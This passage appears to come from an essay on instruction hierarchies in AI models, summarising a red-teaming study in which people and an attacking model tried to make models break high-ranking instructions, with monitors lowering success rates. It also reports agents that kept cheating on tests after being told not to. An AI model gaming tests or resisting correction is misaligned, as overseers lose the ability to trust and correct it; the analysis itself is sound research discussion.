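The instruction hierarchy provides some of this protection. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to try to make models break high-ranking instructions. Their success rate fell from 36.2 percent of tasks with the original GPT-5 Mini to 11.7 percent with the trained version, and to 7.1 percent when a monitor also checked the responses. But the hierarchy protects the highest-ranking instruction even when it is a bad one, so if the harmful order is in the system prompt, only a habit in the model or a barrier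 outside the model can help.

Resistance also has limits. An attacking model's success rate gradually rose as it trained against a fixed version of GPT-5 Mini, though more slowly when a monitor was present. Agents can also resist instructions meant to correct a bad habit, as did the ones that kept cheating on tests after being told not to.

The case for defaults that resist instructions is therefore strongest when the action would be harmful no matter who asked for it, and weakest for matters of style, where projects legitimately differ. Benchmarks such as Harness-IF count it as a fault whenever an agent follows its default instead of an instruction. That makes sense for the coding and workflow rules they contain, but an agent that kept refusing to steal passwords despite an instruction to do so would be behaving correctly.
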